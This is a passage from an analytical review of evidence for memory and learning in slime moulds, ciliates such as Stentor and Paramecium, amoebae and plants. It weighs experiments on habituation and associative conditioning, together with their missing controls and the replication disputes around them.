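Yoneoka and Takamatsu repeated the quinine experiment in Tokyo, using a dose one-eighth as strong and running eight sets of trials in different seasons (*Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, 2023). As in Toulouse, the plasmodia covered more of the quinine bridge each day, while coverage of plain bridges changed little. Crossing speed on quinine did not rise significantly over four days, but speed on plain bridges fell. Yoneoka and Takamatsu found a significant rise only when they divided each quinine speed by the average for that day's controls, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the controls slowing down.

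Yoneoka and Takamatsu also noticed that plasmodia that crossed plain bridges usually formed a branching tree of tubes on the new food, whereas those that crossed quinine increasingly formed a mesh. On the fifth day they cut the network of some trained plasmodia in a Y shape and let the wounds heal. They turned others by 90 or 180 degrees before placing them at the start. The altered plasmodia spread less over the quinine and crossed it more slowly than trained plasmodia with intact networks. Cutting made little difference on plain bridges.

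Yoneoka and Takamatsu conclude that absorbed quinine cannot be the only thing that matters, because turning a cell round does not remove quinine from it. They propose that the chemical alters the cell's internal state and that the network converts this into behaviour. Their argument about absorbed quinine is good. It is less certain that altering the network erased a memory, since a cell with a disrupted network might do worse on any difficult ground. Testing untrained plasmodia with cut networks on quinine would show whether that is so. The mesh may also be a result of avoidance, since plasmodia tended to abandon the quinine bridge behind them, and a plasmodium confined to its food forms a mesh. Meshes contracted faster than trees, but Yoneoka and Takamatsu found no direct link between contraction frequency and how well a plasmodium crossed.

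A third possible store of the past appears in a mathematical model by Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. Two of the group, Atsushi Tero and Toshiyuki Nakagaki, had worked on the tube model of the maze. They did no new experiments but fitted their equations to the quinine data of 2016. The model divides the plasmodium into a front and a rear, each with its own fluid pressure, and the tip advances at a speed

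v = γ(p_r − p_f)

where p_r is the pressure at the rear, p_f is the pressure at the front, and γ is a constant. Each pressure depends on the local amount of a chemical that controls contraction. Quinine touches only the front, where it raises the pressure, and this slows the cell. Some of the extra chemical then leaks to the rear.

When the quinine is gone, the difference between the two pressures soon returns to normal, but both remain higher than before. Speed depends only on the difference, so the cell crosses a plain bridge at its usual pace. On the next quinine bridge, the chemical at the front breaks down much faster than the chemical at the rear. The extra pressure left from the day before therefore disappears at the front but persists at the rear, where it pushes the tip forward, so the cell slows less than it did the first time.

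With the fitted values, the difference loses 63% of its disturbance in about 1.8 hours, while the shared pressure takes about 45 hours. By the retest on the ninth day, 64 hours after the modelled quinine contact ended, only about a quarter of the stored pressure remains, which is how Nishi and colleagues reproduce the recovery. The model has just two linear equations and seven adjustable parameters, and its typical error was 0.9 hours.

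The group chose the model's parameters to fit these data, so the close match is not independent evidence for the mechanism. The model does show that a lingering chemical and cell size could be enough to produce both habituation and recovery, without any stored quinine. But its only memory is shared pressure. If caffeine slowed the cell through the same chemical, training on quinine would also make the cell cross caffeine faster, and in the experiment it did not. The model also fails to reproduce some standard features of habituation, such as the stronger effect of more frequent stimuli. Measuring quinine and the chemicals that control contraction in the same trained cells would help decide between an absorbed repellent and a lingering pressure.

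### Pairing cold with food

Associative learning would be harder to explain by the build-up of one substance, because it depends on linking two events. Reid knows of only one published claim for it in *Physarum*. Shirakawa and colleagues paired food with low temperature. Trained plasmodia later moved towards the cold, while untrained ones avoided it.

The untrained group controls for time and handling but not for exposure to cold alone. Plasmodia that had simply got used to the cold would have behaved the same way as the trained ones, and Dussutour considers this the likely explanation if any learning took place. Cold also changes a plasmodium's metabolism, speed and uptake of chemicals. Shirakawa and colleagues conceded that their results had simpler explanations. A convincing experiment would need a group exposed to cold equally often without food, and another exposed to cold and food at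 unrelated times.

Smith-Ferguson and colleagues suspect that other laboratories have tried to find associative learning in simple organisms, failed, and never published the results. They suggest that a slime mould may gain too little from associations for natural selection to have favoured the ability. They also concede that nobody has tested the slime mould thoroughly enough to rule out associative learning.

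## Whether ciliates and amoebae can learn

Slime moulds take hours to show a response, which slows experiments on associative learning. Ciliates react within a fraction of a second, so an experimenter can give one cell sixty trials in an hour and watch every response. Much of the evidence about learning in single cells therefore comes from two ciliates, *Paramecium* and *Stentor*.

*Paramecium* is a tenth to a third of a millimetre long and swims about a millimetre a second. When it hits an obstacle, it briefly swims backwards, turns, and swims off in a new direction. An electrical impulse triggers this avoiding reaction, as calcium flows into the cell through channels related to those in mammalian nerve and heart cells, so some biologists call it a swimming neuron, according to *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”*. *Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell, about a millimetre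 long in the larger species. It anchors its narrow end to a surface and uses the cilia around its wide end to draw in food. A knock makes it contract into a ball within a few milliseconds, and it takes about a minute to stretch out again. It cannot feed while contracted, so a cell that ignored harmless knocks would eat more.

### Jennings's sequence of reactions

Jennings rested part of his case against Loeb on *Stentor roeseli*. He repeatedly puffed carmine, a red powder, at a cell. The cell at first did nothing, then bent away, changed the beat of its cilia, contracted, and finally let go of its anchorage and swam off. Two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, failed to reproduce this in 1967, and specialists in ciliates dismissed Jennings's result. But Reynierse and Walsh had been unable to obtain *S. roeseli* and had used *S. coeruleus*, which prefers swimming to staying put and left as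 soon as the carmine reached it.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, repeated the experiment with the right species. Carmine rarely had any effect on their cells, so they used plastic beads in water containing sodium azide, a poison. They filmed about 70 cells and recorded the order of each cell's reactions.

Few cells went through Jennings's whole sequence, and individuals differed a great deal, but the responses still tended to follow his order. All 44 detachments in the analysis came after a contraction. Among 44 cells that both contracted and showed a milder response (bending or changing the beat of the cilia), 40 showed the milder response first. With no preferred order, the expected number would be about 22, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the result is more than five standard deviations from chance.

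A cell could produce this order without learning. If beads and azide built up around it with each pulse, and mild reactions needed a smaller dose than contraction, the reactions would appear in Jennings's order. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether a cell was reacting to a pulse's arrival, its length, or the azide left over from earlier pulses. They also call the behaviour decision-making and distinguish it from habituation and conditioning.

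The last step in the sequence, detachment, counts against memory. Dexter and colleagues found that the proportion of cells still attached fell exponentially with each contraction, at a rate of 0.689. The chance of detaching after any one contraction was therefore 1 − e^(−0.689), or 0.50, regardless of how many times the cell had already contracted. So Jennings was right about what the cells do, but the re-test gives little support to the idea that they learn.

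*Paramecium* also changes its reaction when the first one fails. In a dead end too narrow to turn round in, a cell bumps against the wall and backs off some forty times in about a minute, then suddenly swims several millimetres backwards, which may be far enough to get out. Here too something has accumulated inside the cell, and the escape can be explained without calling it learning.

### Getting used to taps

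Habituation in *Stentor coeruleus* is much better evidence. For *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2023), Rajan, Makushok and colleagues built a device that taps the cells with a fixed force at regular intervals, and filmed each cell before and after every tap. The proportion of cells that contracted fell gradually, and it fell faster with weak taps than with strong ones, as the biologist David Wood had found decades earlier.

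The gradual curve was misleading about individual cells. For each of 22 cells, the group tried every tap as a possible dividing line and picked the one where the contraction rates before and after differed most. In 20 cells the drop was statistically significant, with no second significant drop on either side of the line. Each cell seemed to contract at a high rate for a while and then switch to a low one. A gradual decline can look like a step by chance, so the group simulated cells that declined gradually and ran the same analysis on them. The single step fitted the real cells better, though Rajan and colleagues say that this comparison alone cannot strictly rule out a gradual change.

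They describe the behaviour with two states. A responsive cell contracts with probability P₁ and an unresponsive one with the lower probability P₂. At each tap, a responsive cell has a chance p₁₂ of switching off, and an unresponsive one has a chance p₂₁ of switching back. After many taps, the proportion of cells that contract settles at

P = (p₁₂P₂ + p₂₁P₁) / (p₁₂ + p₂₁)

and it gets there with a time constant of 1/(p₁₂ + p₂₁) taps. Suppose, for illustration, that P₁ is 90%, P₂ is 10%, p₁₂ is 8% and p₂₁ is 2%. The proportion contracting starts at 90%, falls to about 50% after ten taps, and ends at 26%. Yet at no time does any single cell have a 50% chance of contracting. Anyone looking for the mechanism should therefore look for a switch, at least when the taps come often. A larger study from Harvard, *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026), found steep drops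 in single cells when the taps were a minute apart and gentler ones when they were two or three minutes apart.

Fatigue does not explain habituation, because a habituated cell still contracts when tapped harder, and cells do not habituate to repeated strong taps. Reduced sensitivity to touch is harder to rule out. In Wood's electrical recordings, the impulse that drives the contraction hardly changed during habituation, but the smaller voltage that the touch receptors produce beforehand shrank. Wood concluded that the receptor channels had begun to open at a different voltage. That is a change in sensing, which is also why methylation in *E. coli* does not count as habituation.

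Two other findings make *Stentor* a better candidate for learning than *E. coli*. Stimulating one part of the cell's surface makes the whole cell less responsive, so some signal inside the cell must spread the change beyond the receptors that the stimulus has worn down. The cell also gets used to taps faster the second time, which psychologists call potentiation. The Harvard group gave cells 60 taps, let them rest for one to five hours, and gave them 60 more. With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest, a typical cell needed about 11 taps to lose half its initial responsiveness in the first series and about a third fewer in the second.

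One of the paper's reviewers, whose laboratory had reported potentiation, had long suspected that the cells had not fully recovered when the second series began. The Harvard group addressed this by comparing how fast responsiveness fell at the same level of responsiveness in each series. A cell that had only partly recovered should behave like a cell partway through its first series, so the curves for the two series should overlap. They did not, and the reviewer called the result very strong. The difference between the series faded over a few hours of rest.

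Experience changes how fast *Stentor* habituates, but it never changes how fast *E. coli* adapts. A fixed rule with one fast and one slow memory store could produce this effect in *Stentor*, so the cell need not be changing its own rules. Ellipse's *Single cells are capable of learning* describes computer models of this kind, in which fast reactions inside the cell produce the immediate response and slower ones hold a trace of earlier stimuli.

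Wood's proposal was that the cell attaches phosphate groups to its receptor channels, which would require no new proteins. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), from the San Francisco laboratory that built the tapping device, supports this. The group gave cells cycloheximide and puromycin, two drugs that stop a cell from making proteins. Such drugs impair learning in animals, but *Stentor* habituated faster with them. Gadye's explanation, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, is that cells which stop making proteins can put more resources into chemically tagging the ones they have. A simpler explanation may be that a cell normally replaces altered receptors with new ones, so a cell that cannot make any loses its responsiveness sooner. The drugs might also just make cells contract less, so the result counts as faster learning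 only if the drugged cells still contract to a strong tap. UCSF's announcement, *No Brain Required* (2026), stresses the similarity to the machinery of neurons, but the effect of these two drugs is a clear difference.

### Gelber's wire

Gelber made the bolder claim that paramecia could learn an association, in this case to cling to a wire that had carried bacteria. She began the work in the late 1940s or early 1950s as a doctoral student at Indiana University. The zoologist Tracy Sonneborn, a former student of Jennings, had made *Paramecium* a standard organism for genetics there. Gelber repeatedly dipped the wire into the culture for 15 seconds, with bacteria on it every third time. Neither of her control groups clung to the clean wire more often afterwards.

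In later experiments at the University of Chicago, Gelber found that paramecia still clung to the wire three hours after training if she had spaced out the sessions, but not if she had crowded them together. Memory in bees and people also lasts longer after spaced training. In still later work, the effect in paramecia lasted up to 12 hours, long enough for a well-fed *Paramecium* to divide twice. Trained cells did not go to the wire when she tested them in the dark.

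The psychologist Donald Jensen raised the objection that leftover bacteria had attracted the cells. He took samples after training and found large numbers of bacteria near the wire and few further away. He also showed that adding bacteria to a culture made paramecia stick to the bottom of the slide. The objection is more plausible given what biologists now know about *Paramecium*. Several substances that bacteria give off attract it, and so does the carbon dioxide that paramecia breathe out. When a paramecium meets fibrous material, it often stops and rests, holding still the cilia that touch the surface. A small residue near the wire could therefore draw a few cells, whose carbon dioxide would draw more.

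Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the slide between trials, that a wire with food attracted more trained cells than food alone, and that Jensen had used bacteria at concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers. Jensen answered that her stirring was not enough to disperse the bacteria. Her result in the dark is the hardest for him to explain, because leftover bacteria should attract cells with or without light. But light might affect how readily paramecia settle on anything, so the test needs untrained groups exposed to leftover bacteria, one in the light and one in the dark.

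Soon afterwards Katz and Deterline replicated Gelber's result, but when they stirred the fluid vigorously after the last training trial, the response to the wire disappeared. They concluded that it had depended on bacteria around the wire, and most later reviewers considered the question settled. Gershman and colleagues, who argue for reopening it, make two replies. One is the psychologist James McConnell's fair objection that Katz and Deterline had not tested what vigorous stirring does to paramecia. He remarked that a well-trained rat might also refuse to run its maze after being shaken hard.

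The other reply is that the stirring itself may have undone the learning. An animal learns little about a tone that goes with food if food is just as common without the tone. Vigorous stirring spreads the bacteria through the dish, so the wire no longer predicts food, and a cell that had learned the connection might drop it. This reply is much less convincing, because a single stirring would have to undo all the training in the short time before the test. It also makes the same prediction as Jensen's explanation, that a response will vanish after stirring, so the experiment can't decide between them.

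Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated conditioning. Her record supports only the weaker conclusion that neither she nor her critics ran the experiment that would have settled the matter. That experiment would involve washing trained cells, moving them to fresh fluid that has never held bacteria from a wire, and testing them there with a clean wire. A second group would receive the same amount of bacteria and the same number of dips at unrelated times, and a third would be washed without training. Testing cells one at a time would stop them from attracting each other. People did accept the criticism of Gelber more readily than the evidence warranted. In The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?*, Gershman says the criticism stuck "because it fit with people's predisposition" about single cells. Gershman and colleagues admit that predisposition may also influence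 people on the other side.

### Shocks, tubes and pairs of taps

A later experiment avoided the problem of leftover food. Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, gave single cells of *Paramecium caudatum* a loudspeaker vibration just before an electric shock. An untrained cell jerks backwards and spins when shocked but does not react to the vibration. Over repeated trials, cells increasingly jerked at the vibration, before the shock arrived. Control cells that received vibrations and shocks at the same intervals, but never together, showed no lasting increase. This is the usual control for sensitization, and the theoretical paper on chemical circuits for learning found it missing in work of this kind.

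The control is good but imperfect, because an animal that never receives a shock with the vibration can learn that the vibration means safety, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. A better control gives shocks and vibrations at random with respect to each other, and Gershman and colleagues credit Hennessey and colleagues with using one. According to Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?*, trained cells kept the response for at least 24 hours, lost it when the vibration came repeatedly without a shock, and regained it with further pairing. They also responded differently to tones of 300 and 500 hertz, which general jumpiness would not explain. This is the strongest evidence for associative learning in a ciliate, but it deserves independent replication because other attempts to condition ciliates with shock or heat have failed.

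Some older results are easily mistaken for learning. Over repeated trials, paramecia in a thin vertical tube got faster at escaping by swimming down and out, as if they had learned that going down brings relief. But when Hinkle and Wood repeated the test with *Stentor* in 1994, the cells swam downwards more and more often even when the way out was at the top.

In March 2026, Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reported a new attempt by Gershman's laboratory, this time with *Stentor coeruleus*. The group gave a few dozen cells a weak tap, which made few of them contract, then a strong one a second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. The cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap over about the first ten pairs, and then the response faded.

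Cells that had learned to associate a weak tap with a strong one would contract early, as these did. But sensitization by the strong taps would produce the same rise in early contractions, and Refractor mentions no control group that received the two kinds of tap at unrelated times. The later fall also needs explaining, because an animal normally keeps responding to a signal while it stays reliable. Habituation to the taps may have outweighed the association. *Stentor* is at least promising for studying this question, because laboratories can now deliver hundreds of measured taps and score every cell's response.

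### Amoebae that turn to the wrong pole

The most widely reported claim of associative learning in a single cell comes from *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues, 2019). The study used *Amoeba proteus*, a large predator that crawls by pushing out parts of its body. In a strong electric field, the amoeba reliably crawls to the negative pole. It also crawls towards nFMLP, a small protein fragment that bacteria release and that may signal food nearby.

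The group placed 180 amoebae in an electric field for half an hour, with the fragment spreading from the positive pole, so that the two attractions pulled in opposite directions. Of these cells, 53% went to the positive pole and nearly all the others to the negative. The researchers then took 85 of the cells that had gone to the positive pole, rested them for five minutes, and put them in a clean chamber with the electric field but without the fragment. This time 82% went to the positive pole, which untrained cells never do.

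Some trained cells then faced a field with its poles swapped. Well over half still moved toward the positive pole, now on the other side, so they were not just continuing in the same direction or returning to the same place. The effect wore off after 44 minutes on average. In a related species, *Metamoeba leningradensis*, 39% of 160 cells went to the positive pole during the pairing, and 71% of those did so again with the field alone.

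| Treatment of *Amoeba proteus* before the test | Cells tested in the field alone | Share going to the positive pole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0% |
| Chemical alone, at least 30 minutes | 50 | 0% |
| Field alone, 30 minutes | 25 | 0% |
| Both together; cell went to the negative pole | 25 | 0% |
| Both together; cell went to the positive pole | 85 | 82% |

These differences are large, and the controls show that neither the chemical nor the field is enough alone. But De la Fuente and colleagues write that they cannot call the behaviour Pavlovian conditioning in the strict sense, because they lacked complete controls. They also suggest that the chemical may instead make some cells reverse their usual reaction to the field for about an hour.

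The possibility that the cells simply reversed their reaction to the field deserves more weight than it has received. A cell that has reversed its reaction will go to the positive pole wherever that pole is, so swapping the poles does not distinguish a reversal from an association. The group also retested mainly cells that had already moved against their usual direction once, and these may have been the ones most easily reversed. The table includes no group that met the two stimuli at separate times, and none in which the chemical was spread evenly through the chamber while the field was on. Cells in the second of these groups could not learn which pole had the food, so if they also went to the positive pole afterwards, the combination of field and chemical would have changed their reaction to electricity without any association.

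*Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (2021), from the same group, extended the work to more than 2,000 cells and a third species, *Amoeba borokensis*, with the same result. The effect is therefore repeatable, at least by that group, but testing more cells does not show which explanation is right.

### What learning in one cell would mean for memory

Most neuroscientists think animals store memories in synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. On the textbook account, a synapse grows stronger or weaker when the cells on either side of it fire close together in time, and a pattern of such changes is the memory. A ciliate has no synapses, so it must store anything it learns some other way. Gershman and colleagues suggest that neurons may have inherited this other mechanism and may still use it.

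"Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells" gives three reasons to doubt that changes in synapses fully explain memory. The proteins in a synapse wear out and are replaced, which makes them an odd place to store a memory for years. Some experiments have separated changes in synapses from remembered behaviour. Finally, Randy Gallistel, one of the paper's four authors, estimates that storing and using information with molecules inside a cell would take roughly 13 orders of magnitude less energy than sending impulses between cells.

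In the 1980s Francis Crick and John Lisman proposed ways that memory could outlast the molecules that store it. An enzyme that restores a chemical tag whenever it disappears can preserve a pattern of tags even though every molecule in it is eventually replaced. Methyl groups on DNA are an example, because when DNA is copied, an enzyme marks the new strand to match the old one. Tags on histones, the proteins around which DNA winds, are another candidate. There is some support from animals. Rats form new patterns of methylation in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, after they learn to fear something. RNA from trained sea slugs makes untrained ones more sensitive. In one kind of conditioning, a single type of neuron, the Purkinje cell, appears to store the interval between the signal and the event.

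The subject has a poor history, however. In the 1960s James McConnell reported that flatworms could acquire memories by eating trained flatworms, and Georges Ungar reported something similar for injections of brain extract in rodents, but careful attempts to repeat such results failed. Researchers also usually think that tags on DNA and histones in neurons help to form a memory without containing it, by controlling which proteins the cell makes, including the ones that rebuild synapses.

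If a ciliate learned to associate two events, that would show that synapses are not necessary for that kind of learning. It would not show that a neuron does the same thing, because the ability might have evolved separately in different lineages. Gershman and colleagues list molecules involved in animal memory that ciliates also have, including calmodulin and several protein kinases. These molecules have many other functions in cells, so their presence is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. There are only partial sequences from *Paramecium* for the NMDA receptor, which is central to many accounts of synaptic learning.

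The experiments on habituation also suggest that ciliates don't store this kind of memory in DNA. In *Stentor*, habituation changes the membrane's receptor channels and doesn't require new proteins. *Spirostomum*, another ciliate, can habituate without a nucleus. Chemical tags on existing proteins would be enough, and synapses use such tags too. So habituation in ciliates fits the idea that memory began inside cells, but it isn't an example of the long-lasting code in DNA or RNA that the more radical theories need.

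Gelber proposed in 1962 that cells code memories in large molecules, and that protozoa and mammals do this in much the same way. She called her theory molecular biopsychology. Her first guess was that *Paramecium* stores memories in its macronucleus, the larger of its two kinds of nucleus. A biologist could test that guess by blocking the enzymes that tag DNA in trained cells and checking whether the cells kept what they had learned. The test would require a procedure that reliably produces associative learning in ciliates in more than one laboratory, and no one has yet established one.

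## Memory and learning in plants and fungi

The ciliate *Stentor* contracts within milliseconds of a knock. Plants and fungi mostly respond by growing, so an experiment that takes an hour with a ciliate can take days or weeks with a plant. Plants and fungi also consist of many cells, and signals have to travel between parts of the body without nerves.

### Signals without nerves

The Venus flytrap catches insects between the two halves of a hinged leaf. Lee's *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?* describes how touching one of the hairs inside the trap leaves an electrical charge that lasts for up to twenty seconds. A second touch within that time pushes the charge past a threshold, setting off an electrical impulse that shuts the trap. The impulse depends on the same kind of voltage change across a cell's membrane as a nerve impulse. The leftover charge is a memory in Lyon's broad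 sense.

The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaflets within a second or two of a touch. Vishton and Bartosh (2025) explain in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?* that the movement happens at swollen joints at the base of the leaves and leaflets. Potassium, chloride and calcium ions move across the membranes of cells in the joint, water follows them, and the cells swell or shrink, which bends the leaf.

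Calcium also signals injury. In thale cress, a small weed used in plant research, a wound releases glutamate, which nerve cells in animals use to signal to one another. Glutamate opens channels that set off a wave of calcium, which travels to distant leaves and triggers their defences. According to the 2026 review *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, biologists generally accept these facts but disagree about whether to call the process information processing in a cognitive sense or sophisticated physiology.

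Hormones work more slowly. When light falls on one side of a shoot, the hormone auxin accumulates on the shaded side and makes the cells there lengthen, so the shoot bends towards the light, a response called phototropism. Plants move mainly by growing, and some researchers treat this growth as behaviour. Velvetleaf, for example, spreads its roots widely when it grows alone, regardless of where the nutrients are. When it shares the soil with a competitor, it restrains its roots by an amount that depends on where the nutrients are. It may do this without counting its neighbours. Vishton and Bartosh point out that nearby roots release signalling chemicals, and that a plant responding to the concentration of these chemicals would behave in much the same way.

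Other responses depend on past conditions. Lee describes pea plants that grow more roots in soil where nutrients are increasing than in richer soil where they are not. To detect an increase, a root needs some trace of the earlier level, just as *E. coli* does. The leaves of the Cretan mallow follow the sun by day and turn during the night to face the coming sunrise. They keep doing this for several days without the sun. An inherited daily clock can explain the timing, but the plant must also have kept a record of the sunrise's direction.

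### Dropping a sensitive plant

A folded *Mimosa* leaf photosynthesizes up to 40% less, so a plant that kept folding at every harmless disturbance would run short of energy. *Habituation as optimal filtering*, a theoretical paper, notes that *Mimosa* reopens its leaves in the rain even though drops keep hitting them. The botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer described in 1873 how the folding response weakens with repetition.

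In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014) tested learning in plants by dropping them repeatedly. Each potted plant sat in a holder on a steel rail and fell 15 centimetres onto foam. The group trained 56 plants, half kept in bright light and half in light about 40% as strong. Each plant had seven series of 60 drops in one day, with a drop every five or ten seconds. The group measured three leaves from tip to tip before each series and again just after it.

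The leaves folded at the first drop but began to reopen after four to six drops. Over the day they opened more and more fully, and eventually they stopped folding altogether. Plants in dim light changed faster, which fits the idea that a plant with little light loses more by closing its leaves.

To check for fatigue, the group shook the plants for five seconds after the sixth series, and the leaves folded. Ten minutes later the plants went through the last series of drops, and by the end their leaves were as open as before the shake. So the plants had stopped responding to drops even though their joints could still move.

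Gagliano and colleagues call this dishabituation, but dishabituation requires the response to the drops to return after the shake, and it did not. The test therefore leaves open whether the plants had become less sensitive to drops. A series of drops also lasted five or ten minutes, long enough for a leaf to fold and reopen, while the shake lasted five seconds. Giving a trained plant a single drop and measuring its leaves immediately would be a fairer comparison.

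In 2017 Biegler argued that the evidence for habituation was insufficient. In *Plants learn and remember*, Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017) report that Biegler objected to the absence of several standard tests and suspected that the plants had run short of energy. They reply that they never set out to test every criterion, that earlier studies had covered others, and that an exhausted plant could not have folded when shaken. The last point is a good answer to complete exhaustion, but a partly exhausted plant might still fold at a more violent disturbance. The group had chosen a shake that, like the drop, made untrained leaves fold, but had not otherwise matched the two. They also say that trained plants responded again to drops after the shake, which would rule out blunted sensing. The 2014 measurements show the opposite, since the leaves were just as open in the series after the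 shake as in the series before it.

The study became famous for its claim that the plants remembered for a month. Six days after training, plants in dim light kept their leaves as open as at the end of the training day, while the response of those in bright light had declined by 23%. Gagliano and colleagues concede that the plants might have relearned quickly during the 60 drops of the retest. After 28 days, the researchers tested another set of plants, which had been moved to the opposite light condition after training. Plants moved from bright to dim light held their leaves further open than ever, while those moved from dim to bright light performed as they had at the end of training.

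However, these plants performed no differently from the way they had in their first series of drops, before they had learned anything, so their result can't show whether they remembered the training. The other group did improve, but untrained plants in dim light also open their leaves more, and the control plants in the retest received just one drop. The experiment needed a control group of untrained plants of the same age that moved to the new light and then had the full 60 drops. *Mimosa* does respond less to a repeated disturbance, and total exhaustion is not the reason, but the evidence that the memory lasts a month is much weaker.

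### Peas in a forked tube

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) make the bolder claim, in *Learning by Association in Plants*, that pea seedlings can learn by association. They grew the seedlings in the dark, each inside a tube that forked into two arms. A blue lamp, which attracts peas, took the place of Pavlov's food, and a small fan took the place of his bell. In each training session the fan blew for an hour, then the fan and lamp were on together for half an hour, then the lamp shone alone for another half hour. The seedlings had three sessions a day for three days, and the lamp changed arms between sessions on a set schedule. For some plants the fan was always on the same arm as the lamp, and for the others it was always on the opposite arm.

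On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, the group left the lamps off. All 19 plants left undisturbed grew into the arm that had last held the lamp. For the other 26, the group placed the fan so that it predicted light in the other arm. If these plants had learned nothing, they too should have followed the last light, but 62% of those trained with the fan beside the lamp and 69% of those trained with it opposite grew into the arm where the fan predicted light.

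In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, Gagliano and colleagues trained plants at different phases of an artificial day. Plants trained in the daytime phase again mostly grew towards the fan, but only 47% and 20% of those trained in the other two phases did. The researchers conclude that peas learn when light would normally be available. In those other two phases, though, the undisturbed plants also no longer reliably grew towards where the light had last been.

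A simpler explanation is what Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, calls "fan-induced amnesia". Perhaps moving air interferes with growth towards the last light, so that the plants end up in either arm at random. In the first experiment, 17 of the 26 tested plants grew as the fan predicted, and random growth would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. Most of the reported effect is therefore the contrast with the undisturbed plants, and a fan that merely disrupted growth would also produce a contrast. The daytime group in the second experiment makes chance a less likely explanation, but with so few plants it is hard to distinguish random growth from learning that works two times in three.

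Markel repeated the experiment with more plants. An observer who had no other part in the work scored them in random order, without knowing their treatment. In the original study, the two experimenters did the scoring. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the fan had no effect.

| | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Pea variety | Massey Gem | Green Arrow |
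| Fan beside lamp: plants tested with fan / left undisturbed | 13 / 10 | 61 / 60 |
| Fan opposite lamp: plants tested with fan / left undisturbed | 13 / 9 | 42 / 40 |
| Effect of the fan, beside lamp | p = 0.003 | p = 0.34 |
| Effect of the fan, opposite lamp | p = 0.002 | p = 0.39 |
| Undisturbed plants | All followed the last light | Slight tendency to follow it |

Markel found no sign of learning, but the result is hard to interpret because the peas barely followed the light, as the last row shows. This left little light-following for a learned response to overcome or for a fan to disrupt. Markel ran extra groups to look for the disruption and found no significant effect of the fan, but these groups have the same weakness. About 40% of all the plants were also not counted because they reached the fork too early or too late.

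Pavlov's method needs a stimulus that always produces the response. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) argue in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that learning should not be expected without one. They suggest that light leaked between Markel's mazes, which stood close together in a small cabinet. Their own mazes stood about 20 centimetres apart in a large dark room.

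In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020), Markel concedes that the cabinet had somewhat more background light. But each plant got most of its light from its own lamp, and the background was brighter only while the lamps were on. When Markel adjusted pictures of the two set-ups to a common scale, most of the apparent difference in brightness disappeared. Markel also asks why the original peas followed the light so perfectly. Other experiments on phototropism use three to 24 hours of light from one side, and thale cress seedlings have barely begun to bend after an hour, whereas the light in the forked tubes came mostly from above, for an hour at a time, after earlier sessions on the other side.

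This last argument is the strongest in the exchange, because the undisturbed plants' perfect score made the fan's effect look so large. It doesn't show that the original result was wrong, since the two varieties may differ and Markel had to choose lamps without knowing the original model. A useful next experiment would first have to reproduce the reliable growth towards the last light. It would then need a third group, trained with the fan's position unrelated to the lamp's. If two-thirds of trained plants really follow the fan, an experimenter would need about 85 plants that reach an arm to have a good chance of distinguishing the result from a 50:50 split.

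More than one group has reported associative learning in plants, but no other laboratory is known to have repeated any of the results. *Debunking a myth*, a 2020 critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review of the older conditioning experiments, most from the 1960s. Some had positive results, but nobody had replicated any of these. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (Farkas, Király and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the pea dispute and mentions no successful repeat by another laboratory.

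### Tomato genes and counted days

Farkas and colleagues tested for associative learning in plants by measuring gene activity instead of growth. Drought-stressed tomato plants give off ultrasound, so the group asked whether plants could learn to link ultrasound with drought. They exposed some plants to five minutes of ultrasound and then watered them with a solution that mimics drought. Five days later they gave these plants one of the two stimuli alone, and two days after that they measured the activity of four genes, two that respond to drought and two that respond to ultrasound. In three of the four, the stimulus the gene does not normally respond to now changed its activity in the way its usual stimulus had.

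There were 168 plants, but only three for each treatment at each sampling. The group measured the change against plants that had received the combined treatment but no later stimulus. That comparison shows that the second stimulus had an effect, but not that the earlier pairing mattered. A plant already under stress might respond to any further disturbance with the same genes, which would be sensitization. Testing whether the pairing mattered requires a comparison with plants exposed to ultrasound and drought several days apart.

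Vishton and Bartosh asked whether *Mimosa* can count. They kept 18 pots in a dark tent where the lights came on two days out of every three. After about 15 days, the plants moved more in the hours before dawn on days with light than on the dark day. An internal rhythm with a three-day period could explain this, so they shortened the day to 20 hours, and the plants adjusted almost at once. They then changed the length of the day at random after every three-day cycle. The pattern still appeared, though less regularly, when the day lasted between 12 and 24 hours.

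The changes in day length make a fixed rhythm unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against the possibility that the plants respond to how much light energy they have stored. The dark day always follows two periods of light, so a plant has more energy in reserve on that morning than on either of the others. The pattern developed slowly over two weeks, which is some evidence against this explanation, although plants also acclimatize to a new light regime over such a period. The pots stood close together in one tent, and the camera recorded the movement of the whole group, so the study is closer to one observation than to 18. Vishton and Bartosh call for replication with more controls.

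### Climbing towards a support

Peas also climb. The growing tip of the shoot swings slowly round, and a tendril coils when it touches a support. Lee mentions that some pea plants respond to a touch only later, when conditions become suitable, so they must store some record of the touch until then.

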